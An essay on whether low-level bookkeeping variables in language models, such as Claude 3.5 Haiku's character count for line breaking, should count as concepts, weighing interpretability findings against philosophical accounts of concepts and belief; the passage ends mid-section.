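# Whether low-level bookkeeping variables in neural networks should count as concepts

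## Counters, depth trackers and the two meanings of "concept"

Bookkeeping variables are internal quantities that a neural network tracks to produce well-formed output. Examples include its position in a text, the number of brackets still open, and the number of characters already on the current line. Large language models learn to track such quantities without being told to. Researchers who study the insides of these models often use "concept" for anything a model represents, whether a city or a character count. Philosophers tend to reserve the word for the parts that thoughts are made of, and it is far from obvious that a character count is one of those.

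### How a transformer reads

The standard design for a language model is the transformer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives one integer for each token rather than the letters themselves. In its basic training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast amount of text.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how a language model works by following a single token through the network. The model first converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers rather like a dictionary entry for the token out of context, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in pairs. The first is an attention layer, in which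 many attention heads work in parallel, each retrieving useful information from the residual streams of earlier tokens. For the token "bank", a head might bring in the fact that "mud" and "fish" appeared nearby, which shows that the word means a riverbank. The second layer, a multi-layer perceptron, processes the enriched vector without reading from any other token's stream. After many such pairs, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

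The input doesn't include the number of letters in each token or the position of the right-hand margin, so a model that needs those numbers has to compute them.

### Features, probes and interventions

The numbers inside a network at a given moment are its activations. A feature is a direction in those activations that is active when some property is present. The main example in Beckmann and Queloz is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron rarely stands for one thing. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into a few features at a time. They still disagree about how faithfully these tools recover the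 features a model actually uses.

Someone who already suspects what a model is tracking can look for it with a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to read a quantity off the activations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the residual stream near the start of the network to predict the number of characters since the last line break. Its predictions were nearly perfect (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the activations contain the character count, but not that the model uses it, because a network can carry information that never affects what it writes.

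To settle that, a researcher has to change or delete an internal state and see whether the output changes. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the small part of the residual stream that carries the count, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. When they overwrote the count with the average activation for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. The bridge feature passed a similar test. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

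### What models keep count of

The simplest bookkeeping variable is a token's position in the text. Someone writing a hundred-word summary has a rough sense of how far along they are without counting.

Nesting depth is the number of brackets, quotations or clauses open at a given point. Anyone who puts one parenthesis inside another has to remember to close both.

Line length involves two quantities, the number of characters since the last line break (the character count) and the maximum that the document keeps to (the line width). Gurnee and colleagues compare keeping within the line width to writing a birthday card, where you can see that you are running out of room. A model can't see the page, but much of its training text (source code, old emails, court rulings) is cut to a fixed width, so it has to predict line breaks to predict the next token well.

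Older networks also have such variables. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained a network that reads one character at a time on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. One memory cell acted as a line-length counter, starting high after each line break and decaying with every character. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or became more active as code became more deeply indented. One quotation cell kept its state for around 230 characters, although training could only pass a learning signal back over 100.

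A network can track nesting depth with a simple mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all the connections in small transformers to zero so that the remaining ones were easy to follow. One model had to choose whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or two. Every opening bracket activated a detector. An attention head averaged the detector's signal over the text so far and wrote the result into the residual stream, and a later head checked whether the average was high enough to call for two closing brackets.

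### The broad sense and the narrow sense

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, usually uses "concept" broadly to mean any property that a network represents and uses. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on labelling features automatically, states the common assumption that models encode concepts along linear directions, often known as features. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), defines concepts as human-understandable descriptions of patterns or properties that a model has learned to represent. Its examples range from words beginning with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. A counter easily fits that definition, and Gao and colleagues list "depth of list nesting" among the "simple concepts" to which their neurons correspond.

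Gurnee and colleagues use "concept" in the same way, though only in passing. They introduce the line-breaking computation by describing "features that represent different concepts it needs to track", and list the current position in the line and the line width first. But in their discussion they suggest that the early layers, where the counting happens, are best thought of as perception, the part of the model that *sees* the text. They also liken the counting features to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They don't argue for either description, so it would be unfair to treat either as a theory. Still, the two are in tension, because seeing that the card is nearly full is different from having a thought about the width of cards.

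Philosophers mostly use "concept" in a narrow sense, for a representation that can be freely recombined with others in thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts of birds and flying, and can reuse either one to think that birds swim or that planes fly. Gareth Evans made this a condition on having concepts, which he called the generality constraint. Many representations that sort things into categories don't obviously meet it. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, so something in them must sort the two, but a small child can hear the difference without being able to think about the sound "r".

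Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows how the narrow sense of "concept" carries over to machines. He describes the standard view that concepts are the parts of propositions, so the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large contains a concept of the bridge. Representing something takes much less than having a concept in this sense. He suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as being 60 degrees, even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

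### Vehicle and content

Humans have concepts of length and number, and a typesetter may think about line widths all day, so line length is not too mundane to be the subject of a concept. It is unclear, however, whether the thing inside the model that tracks line length is itself a concept. A distinction from the philosophy of mind helps here.

A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a content, the thing that state stands for. In a map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the network and sometimes a property of the input. The LessWrong post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers, in which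 "features" can mean either things that weights connect or the whiskers of a cat.

The term "human concept" invites the same confusion. A researcher who reports a human concept in a model may mean that its *content* is familiar to people, or that its *vehicle*, the internal state carrying that content, does for the model what a concept does for a person. A character count clearly qualifies in the first sense, so the disagreement is over whether it qualifies in the second.

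It can also be hard to say what a state represents. The bracket counter of Gao and colleagues takes an average, so a long enough nested list dilutes the signal, and the model then closes the list with one bracket where it needs two. The state might represent only the density of opening brackets, or its function might be to track depth, in which case it misrepresents depth on the long list. Beckmann and Queloz describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that supports the second reading. Training selects internal states for what they do, which gives them a function, and a state with a function can get things wrong. The second reading seems better, since training rewarded closing lists correctly.

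### Three positions

The machinery view holds that bookkeeping variables are representations but not concepts. A defender can accept the results of every probe and intervention, because these establish only that the model represents the count and uses it, as a thermostat does with temperature. The count appears to have no use outside its one job, since deleting it disrupts line breaks and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. Saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes between fixation points, are a human parallel. A reader's brain must work out how far each jump should go, but we wouldn't normally list that distance among the reader's concepts. The deletion result is weaker support than it looks, though, because it shows where the count matters in ordinary text, and a person's concept of a semicolon might not matter in many more places.

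The concept view holds that bookkeeping variables are concepts in the same sense as the model's representations of cities or verbs. Its main appeal is consistency. For Beckmann and Queloz, a feature is the functional analogue of a concept when it gathers many different appearances of one thing under a single representation that then drives behaviour. Their central example is a bridge. Applying their test to a counter extends their argument, but the counter seems to pass, because the model maps countless different 42-character strings of words to roughly the same internal state and acts on it. The representations also look alike. Gurnee and colleagues note that the rippling curve along which the model arranges character counts resembles the curves other researchers have found for colours, dates and years. If the counter must be shown to recombine in thought before it qualifies as a concept,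 so must the bridge feature, and getting a model to insist that it is a bridge doesn't show this.

On what might be called the verbal view, the two sides agree about the model and disagree only about what "concept" means. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means, so that, roughly, agreeing on the meaning would end it. He retells William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back.

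By that standard, a good part of this dispute is verbal. In the broad sense, a character count is a concept more or less by definition, and philosophers can accept that. But people who agree on the narrow sense can still disagree about whether a model's count recombines with its other representations, or whether the model can use it when someone asks how long a line is. Those are questions about the network that experiments can help answer.

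### Why the label matters

Chalmers also points out that some words, such as "torture" and "terrorism", carry associations strong enough to make a verbal question a practical one. "Concept" is a milder case, but it suggests thought, and a reader who learns that a model is full of human concepts will probably conclude that it thinks somewhat as people do. If those concepts include line counters, part of the evidence for that conclusion is things people handle without thinking about them.

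Some researchers already want a stricter standard. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that finding features one can describe in human terms isn't enough, and that claims about human concepts in models require evidence that the features work the way people's concepts do. *From Found to Designed* (2026) holds that the features recovered so far "fall far short of human concepts", and cites evidence that only a fraction of them reappear when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder on the same language model from a different random start. Bookkeeping variables might do better. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same character-count features when they varied the size of their own feature-finding tool. Line counters also turned up in a recurrent network in 2015 and in a commercial transformer ten years later, though they were similar in function and not shown to be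 matching features. Neither result repeats the retraining test, but they suggest that bookkeeping variables could score better on it than many features with more concept-like names, which would be awkward for the machinery view.

The question also matters for safety. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. He warns that a list of active concepts would not be enough, since the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Anyone building such a log must also decide whether to include "41 characters so far". The count could at least be part of a thought on the concept view, while on the machinery view it belongs in a separate record of how the system produces text, which an overseer looking for the system's goals could usually leave out.

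## What theories of concepts require

Suppose a model is writing an email that wraps at 80 characters, and the word it just wrote brings the line to 42. Its residual stream carries a count of 42, which helps determine where the line will end. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed conditions that a state like this would have to meet to be a concept. Nearly all of them had people or animals in mind, and some were writing about beliefs rather than concepts, so applying their conditions to a character count takes some extrapolation.

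### Elements of deliberate thought

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as "recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts". The same representations may also occur in memory, perception or unconscious processing, so a concept only has to be usable in deliberate thought. A small child who can hear the difference between "r" and "l" but can't think about either sound has a representation that doesn't meet this definition.

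Many adults have a concept of the sound "r", which they use when they talk about accents. That concept may not be the same thing as whatever sorts the sounds when they listen. Similarly, a model that can discuss line lengths with a user presumably represents line length somehow for that purpose, but it could have a concept of line length that is separate from the count it uses to break lines.

Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, stresses that people also use concepts in deliberate thought to work out what to do or what is true when nothing in front of them prompts it. Someone in the shower can wonder whether 42 characters will fit on a luggage label. By contrast, a model's count of 42 is in the residual stream because the current line has 42 characters, and a new count replaces it at the next token. The count therefore fits this description poorly, unless the same state also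 appears when the model is planning a line it hasn't written.

### Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans's generality constraint is the usual way to spell out "recombinable". Evans, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, describes the thought that some object x is F as the exercise of "two separable capacities". One is the capacity to think of x, which the thinker could also use to think that x is G or H. The other is a conception of what it is to be F, which the thinker could also apply to other objects.

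The count seems to represent that this line is 42 characters long. Suppose the model can also represent that the email's subject heading is in French. If both representations are made of concepts, the model should be able to reuse the parts to represent all of these:

- This line is in French.
- The subject heading is 42 characters long.
- The previous line was 42 characters long.
- No line in this email is 42 characters long.
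- If the customer's name is 42 characters long, it won't fit on the badge.

The thought about French tests only how the model represents the line. The others test the count, because they require whatever represents "42 characters long" to be separable from the current line and applicable to something else. It isn't obvious that the count has a part that could be separated this way. A fuel gauge at the halfway mark can only represent its own tank as half full, and no part of the needle represents the tank separately from the level.

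In Evans's example, the brain has to represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears to work out where a sound is coming from. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, quotes Evans's remark that this does not commit us to saying the brain can represent the speed of light, or the distance between anything else. A character count looks much the same, since it gives the length of one thing for one purpose.

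A few missing combinations wouldn't prove that the count fails the constraint. Evans meant the constraint as an ideal, and a person who can't form some thought after a blow to the head may still have the concepts for it. By contrast, the representation of the distance between the ears doesn't recombine even when everything is working. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. A weaker constraint might allow a count to qualify as a concept even if it combined with only a modest range of other things.

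Philosophers have had a similar debate about pigeons, which can tell larger amounts from smaller ones. Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that the states behind this ability violate the generality constraint and so aren't conceptual. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that pigeons probably lack numerical concepts but could have "numerical-ish" ones, which represent amount and could meet the constraint. Perhaps "42" likewise describes the model's count too exactly. If the state represents something like "about half full", the combinations to look for are less exact, such as the thought that the heading is about as long as this line.

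If the count isn't a concept, philosophers would disagree about why. Evans held that perception has a different kind of content from thought. Grzankowski thinks this view creates a problem without any benefit, because people can believe exactly what they see, which is hard to explain if seeing and believing have different kinds of content. He thinks the difference lies in what the thinker can do. On his approach, the count could have the same content as the written sentence "this line has 42 characters" and still not be a concept, because the model couldn't recombine it.

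### Stich on beliefs and the states behind them

Evans's constraint concerns the parts of thoughts, while Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a related distinction between whole states. He noticed that many states carry information and help cause beliefs without seeming to be beliefs themselves. He called these states subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief, and gave three examples.

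Grammar is one case. After seeing a few examples, people with no training can consistently sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They believe that a given sentence is grammatical but can't say how they know. Something in them presumably stores information about the grammar of their language. Stich supposes for illustration that it stores the rules themselves, though he doubts this is how it really works.

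Depth perception is another example. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random 100-by-100 pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must register the mismatch between the two eyes, called binocular disparity, but the viewer can report only that some dots look nearer.

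The last comes from Eckhard Hess, who showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched one. They couldn't say why, and mostly couldn't find any difference between the pictures.

Stich thinks beliefs differ from these states in two ways. The first is access. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and she can become aware of the belief by attending to it. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by granting that some mechanism may block access to a belief. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature cannot be reported.

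The pupils are an awkward case for Stich, since some of the men might have noticed the difference if told to look at the eyes. He answers that the instruction would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name brings up something she already believed. This distinction matters for language models, because a model that correctly tells a user how long a line is may have drawn on the count, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

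Stich's other mark of belief is inferential integration. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that it does, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in whatever helps you understand English, you won't draw that conclusion. On this account, subdoxastic states can lead to beliefs, but each leads only to a narrow range of them. The state that registers disparity, for example, leads to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene.

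Beliefs are also much easier to acquire than the corresponding states in your visual system. You could learn that a dot on the left retina is slightly displaced compared with its partner on the right from a person you trust, from an instrument, or by reasoning from almost anything else you believe. Stich thinks that probably no belief could lead you by inference to the visual state that corresponds to this displacement.

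A writer who believes that a line has 42 characters can infer that it would fit in a 50-character form field, or that she has lost a bet about its length. She can form the belief by counting or by hearing it from an editor. The model's count comes from the tokens on the line, and its only known use is in helping with line breaks. The count therefore seems subdoxastic (below the level of belief), but no one has tested this yet.

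### From beliefs to concepts

Stich was writing about beliefs, and a state can fail to be a belief for reasons unrelated to concepts. Someone who imagines that the line has 42 characters, without believing it, still uses the concepts of a line and of 42. So showing that the count isn't a belief wouldn't by itself show that it contains no concepts.

Integration carries over to neural networks better than access does, but some inferences tell us more about concepts than others. The inference about Chomsky requires only "if this, then that" and "this", so it doesn't depend on the rule's internal structure. In another of Stich's examples, someone who believes that a girl's pupils are enlarged and that her earlobes are enlarged may conclude that several of the girl's features are enlarged. This inference gives evidence about concepts because it requires finding the same element, *enlarged*, in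 both beliefs. For the count, the equivalent would be to combine "this line is 42 characters" with "the heading is 42 characters" and conclude that they are the same length.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people's representations of grammatical rules aren't conceptual because they are insulated from everything else those people believe. Unawareness alone wouldn't make them nonconceptual. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun are hardly ever aware of believing it, but the belief still requires the concepts of the earth and the sun.

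Martin Davies argued that concepts explain the other marks of belief. On his proposal, as Skidelsky (2007) describes it in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, a state's content is accessible if being in that state enables the subject to have thoughts with that content, which requires having the relevant concepts. Skidelsky accepts that there is an intuitive difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states, but she argues that neither access, nor integration, nor concepts draws a principled line between them. If she is right, there may be no exact point at which a count would become a belief as the model used it more widely.

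### Harman's objection and Stich's reply

Gilbert Harman had in effect already rejected the distinction in his 1973 book *Thought*. People use cues such as texture and overlapping surfaces to judge how far away things are. Harman finds it natural to call this inference, just as it is natural to say that a computer infers things. In his view, the way things look is itself a product of inference, which starts from the stimulation of the retina. Since the perceiver uses this stimulation as people use beliefs in inference, Harman sees some reason to say that the perceiver believes it.

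Stich accepts that much of perception may turn out to be inference, if the process proves similar enough to ordinary reasoning. He rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inferences. He denies that this disagreement is only about words. If the old boundary separates states that work differently, then anyone who follows Harman in extending "belief" to cover both will need a new word for what people now call beliefs.

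Stich also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe. Harman concedes that the typical perceiver knows nothing about his retinal nerve, and suggests that the stimulation represents something that can't easily be put into words. Stich thinks it is easy enough to put into words. He thinks the belief seems so odd because the perceiver would have no access to it and could draw hardly any conclusions from it, so rewording it wouldn't make it less odd.

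One can adapt Harman's argument to defend the concept view. The model computes with its count much as it computes with its representation of Paris, so if one is a concept, the other is too. Stich's reply also applies. Both states take part in computation, but one may be far more isolated than the other, and if so, we should have a term for the difference. The reply doesn't establish that this difference exists in a language model, and finding out would require examining the network's internals.

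### When access and integration come apart

Stich ends his paper by wondering why access and integration go together, and guesses that it isn't an accident. Later philosophers have tried to separate the two. Declan Smithies gives two variations on the Chomsky example in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. In one, you can consciously judge that the rule holds, but you don't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. In the other, you infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but you aren't disposed to judge that the rule holds. Smithies finds both combinations irrational. In the first case, he says, you are committed to drawing the conclusion, so your state is a belief even though it is isolated. In the second you have no such commitment, so your state isn't a belief, however well integrated it is. He concludes that access determines whether a state is a belief.

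Smithies uses "access" to mean a disposition to cause conscious experiences of judging, and he denies that a creature without consciousness could have beliefs at all. If language models aren't conscious, his criterion rules out both the character count and everything the model represents about Paris, so it can't distinguish between them. A functional notion of access, on which a state is available for report and deliberate use, can at least separate some states of a model from others. Skidelsky favours a functional notion for this debate in any case, partly because it is debatable whether beliefs have any felt quality.

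Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, questions whether Smithies has separated access from integration. Smithies's book also uses the example of Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They can report the belief but tend not to connect it with the rest of what they believe. Malmgren points out that these patients very plausibly have some impairment, so the belief may still be integrated in the relevant sense, with something interfering. She has the same worry about the first Chomsky case. It matters whether something has cut the belief off from its normal connections or whether the state, given its place in the mind's normal design, never had any. She does think some states are well integrated without being consciously accessible.

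That difference matters for a transformer too. Every later layer can read the residual stream, so the basic architecture doesn't prevent other computations from using the count. If the model uses the count only for line breaks, the most likely reason is that training never rewarded another use. That would make the count more like the distance between the ears than like a delusion. It also makes sense to test separately whether a model can report the count and whether it can reason with it, since it might be able to do only one.

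### "Subpersonal" and "implementation-level"

Calling the count subpersonal or a matter of implementation, as a defender of the machinery view might, does little to settle whether it is a concept.

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between the personal and the subpersonal in 1969. Personal-level descriptions are about the whole person, such as someone who sees a cup and decides to pick it up. Subpersonal descriptions are about the parts of the person that make this possible, such as the stages of visual processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of zero-crossings, from David Marr's theory of vision. These are points where a measure of how brightness is changing across an image passes through zero, and they help to locate edges. The visual system may represent them, but the average person has no concept of a zero-crossing. John McDowell has argued that subpersonal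 states have content only in an "as if" sense, though the encyclopedia notes that this goes against the practice of cognitive scientists.

It is hard to say what in a language model would correspond to the person. It might be the whole network, or the assistant character that the network produces in conversation. If it is the character, calling the count subpersonal may just mean that the assistant can't report or use it, which is the same question of access. Being subpersonal also doesn't rule a state out as a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* quotes Christopher Peacocke discussing the idea that having a concept always depends on some subpersonal state that involves a mental representation. If so, a person's grasp of *bridge* also depends on subpersonal states.

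"Implementation-level" is worse, because it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of explanation for an information-processing system, which a cash register illustrates. At the computational level, the register adds up prices, because that is how shops work out what a customer owes. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices in some notation, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or transistors physically carry out the procedure.

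In Marr's terms, the computational level of line breaking is the task of keeping text within the line width. The character count belongs to the algorithmic level, because it is a representation that the model's procedure for choosing a break operates on. The implementation level is the hardware, meaning the chips and the electrical states that store the numbers. A feature for Paris is also a representation that the model's procedures operate on, so it belongs to the algorithmic level too. Marr's levels therefore give no reason to call one of them a concept and the other machinery. People who call the count "implementation-level" usually mean that counting characters is part of how the model writes an email and not part of what the email is about. That may well be true, but it is a different distinction from Marr's.

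### The best case for the concept view

So far the count has faced conditions that suit the machinery view. Other accounts of concepts ask for less.

Beckmann and Queloz tie what they call conceptual understanding to forming features. A feature is a dimension along which the model learns to tell inputs apart because doing so helps with its task. They compare this to John Dewey's view that the test of an idea is its consequences, which for a language model are better or worse predictions. To decide what a feature stands for, they check whether it responds to its object, whether it responds *most* strongly only to that object, and whether changing it changes the output. Some of their features, such as one for refusing to answer, concern the writing of text itself rather than things in the outside world. They don't discuss character counts, but a count would fit among these.

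However, they claim a likeness to human concepts only "in relevant respects", and say that not all features will correspond to concepts that people have. Conceptual understanding is also only the lowest of their three tiers. The middle tier is understanding of the state of the world, in which the model connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The highest tier is a grasp of principles that unify many facts. A follower of Evans could reply that much of what philosophers want from concepts appears only at the middle tier, where the model combines features. Representing the count would then be an instance of the lowest kind of understanding, but would lack what makes that kind interesting in humans.

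Other philosophers identify concepts with abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A model that can tell a line of 42 characters from one of 70, and act accordingly, seems to have at least the first of these abilities. If telling things apart and acting accordingly were enough, it would be hard to deny concepts to any animal or infant that represents the world, as discussed in the encyclopedia's article on nonconceptual content. It would also be hard to deny them to some thermostats, which suggests that drawing inferences is an important part of having a concept.

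The abilities view is also an awkward fit for interpretability research, because its supporters often adopt it out of doubt that internal representations exist or explain anything. Michael Dummett argued that if a mental item is supposed to explain what someone understands by a word, we then have to explain how that item gets its own meaning. On the abilities view, a model could have the concept of a 42-character line, but a direction in its residual stream could not *be* that concept. The direction could at most be part of what gives the model the relevant ability.

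The philosopher Quilty-Dunn gives the concept view more support. He argues that concepts are simply representations of a certain sort, and that in principle they don't require any particular mental abilities, such as being able to use a concept without a stimulus to prompt it. He also argues from experiments that our perceptual representations of objects are already conceptual, and that they develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, the count's dependence on the text and its few uses aren't enough to rule it out as a concept. But it would still have to be the right sort of representation. Quilty-Dunn says that these perceptual representations have a propositional structure, so the count would presumably need the right kind of structure too. That brings back the question of whether one part of it means "this line" and another means "42 characters long".

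### Does "concept" name one kind of thing?

Edouard Machery would reject the search for a single requirement. Psychologists have found that people categorise things in several ways. To decide whether something is a bird, people may compare it with a prototype (a set of typical features), compare it with particular birds they remember, or rely on a small theory of what makes something a bird. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Machery argues that prototypes, remembered examples and theories have too little in common to form one scientific kind, and that psychologists would do better to drop the word "concept".

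The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws a milder conclusion from the same findings. It uses "concept" for the representation itself and "conception" for the information that goes with it. Someone's conception of Paris may include the fact that it is the capital of France, along with images and feelings. This distinction reveals a further weakness in the case for calling the count a concept. A typesetter who thinks about a line of 42 characters can draw on plenty of other knowledge, for instance that newspaper columns are narrow and that long lines are tiring to read. There is no obvious reason to think the count gives the model access to similar knowledge.

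Machery's argument is about the knowledge people use to categorise things, so it doesn't show that "concept" is ambiguous in the particular way that divides interpretability researchers from philosophers. But it does make relying entirely on the word seem unwise. Dropping the word wouldn't end the disagreement, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers using "concepts₁" for mental representations, "concepts₂" for abilities and "concepts₃" for abstract meanings, and notes that much the same disputes would return, about which of these exist and what they explain. One can set the labels aside and examine what the count does.

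### Five tests

The conditions above amount to five properties that can be tested in a network. Much of the basis for the first two comes from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). They describe a widely shared view that a representation must carry information about something and that the system must use this information. They also report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief-like states in language models, one of which is that the same decoding method should work across domains.

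| Test | What the count of 42 would have to do | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the system | Change where the line breaks when a researcher changes the count | Millière and Buckner; Beckmann and Queloz |
| General across contexts | Take the same form in prose, source code and a French letter | Herrmann and Levinstein; Beckmann and Queloz |
| Combinable | Join with other representations, as in "the heading is 42 characters long" | Evans; Stich on integration |
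| Reportable | Lead the model to answer "42" when someone asks | Stich on access |
| Settable by being told | Change when someone tells the model that the line is longer than it looks | Stich on how people acquire beliefs |

Strong evidence that a model uses a variable would include cases where the variable is wrong. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to check whether a model's error comes from misrepresenting something. Suppose a model that keeps a count of each line's length breaks a line too early. If a probe shows that the count was too high, and lowering it makes the model break the line in the right place, then the model probably misrepresented the length. A count that can be wrong in this way is more than a physical trace of the text.

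Generality across contexts is a weaker demand than Evans's generality. A model could represent a count the same way in every document and still apply it only to the current line. Even this weaker generality can be hard to establish. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original examples.

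Reports raise the same difficulty as Stich's case of the pupils. A model that says "42" may have counted again instead of using its existing count. To show that the answer came from the existing count, a researcher would have to change that count and see whether the answer changes too.

In Stich's paper, being told something is only an illustration of how freely beliefs connect with one another, but it is also a useful test. We could tell the model that a 20-character label, which it can't see, will appear at the start of the line. A person would allow for the label and stop sooner. If the model did the same, its internal count might have gone from 42 to 62, or it might have stayed at 42 while another part of the network made the correction. Only the first result would show that a statement can set the count, and we would need a probe to tell the two apart.

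Whatever the results for the count, researchers should run the same tests on the features for cities and verbs. If the count fails a test, that is evidence against calling it a concept only if those features pass.

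## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues, most of them Anthropic researchers, traced the model's character count from the first layer to the line break that the count helps produce. Their study, first published online in October 2025, is probably the most complete account of a bookkeeping variable in any large language model. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights.

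### Tin or aluminum

The main example is a passage about engineers choosing a metal, in lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line first. In another version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". The line is still 42 characters long, but a space and "tin" would bring it only to 46, so the model should write the word on the same line. Haiku gets both right, and in the aluminum version it gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

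To do this, the model has to combine the character count (42) with the line width (50) to get the number of characters remaining (8), and compare that with the length of the next word. The passage never states the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. One of them has 49 characters, and the next line starts with "the". Adding a space and "the" to the first line would have brought it to 53 characters, so the width must be between 49 and 52.

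The researchers took a varied collection of prose, removed the line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Estimating the count

The vector the model looks up for each token contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers add these lengths up. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the current and earlier tokens, and it copies most from the tokens that receive the most attention.

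The heads estimate the line's length from the number of tokens since the last line break, rather than counting one character at a time. One head in the first layer attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens, during which its output indicates a count of roughly 5 to 20 characters. It then starts to spread its attention over the most recent tokens, and by about the eighth token it no longer attends to the line break. A token averages about five characters with its space, so the head's output now indicates a count of about 40. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are shorter than usual and raises it if they are longer. Other heads do the same at different distances from the line break.

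Five heads in the first layer together predict the count well (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads across the first two layers predict it better (R² = 0.97). The second-layer heads can use the first layer's estimate as well as the token lengths.

After the second layer, Claude 3.5 Haiku's state is closer to an estimate of the character count, such as "about 40", than to an exact count, such as "42". Probes that had to pick out the exact count at that point were typically off by about 5 characters. This is consistent with the simpler linear probe's R² of 0.985, because errors of 5 characters hardly lower R² when counts run up to 150. The next few layers sharpen the estimate.

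### Ten features along a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues broke the model's activations down into features, they found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the character count. Each responds to a range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. At the end of the aluminum line, a feature that responds mainly between 35 and 55 characters was active, and so was one that responds mainly between 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count goes up, so the model distinguishes short lengths more finely than long ones, as people and animals do with small and large numbers.

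The researchers then averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions of the residual stream capture 95% of the variation among them. The ten features sit at intervals along this curve, and the relative strengths of two or three neighbouring features determine the position between them.

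Someone using a linear probe could easily miss the curve, just as you can work out which step a person is on from their height on a spiral staircase without learning that the staircase curves. The researchers began by training probes of this kind, without much success. They say they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. They learned that these two were separate only from the features.

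### Why a curve works better than a straight line

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. It could also use a single direction and represent a higher count with a longer vector. This takes only one dimension, but it causes two problems.

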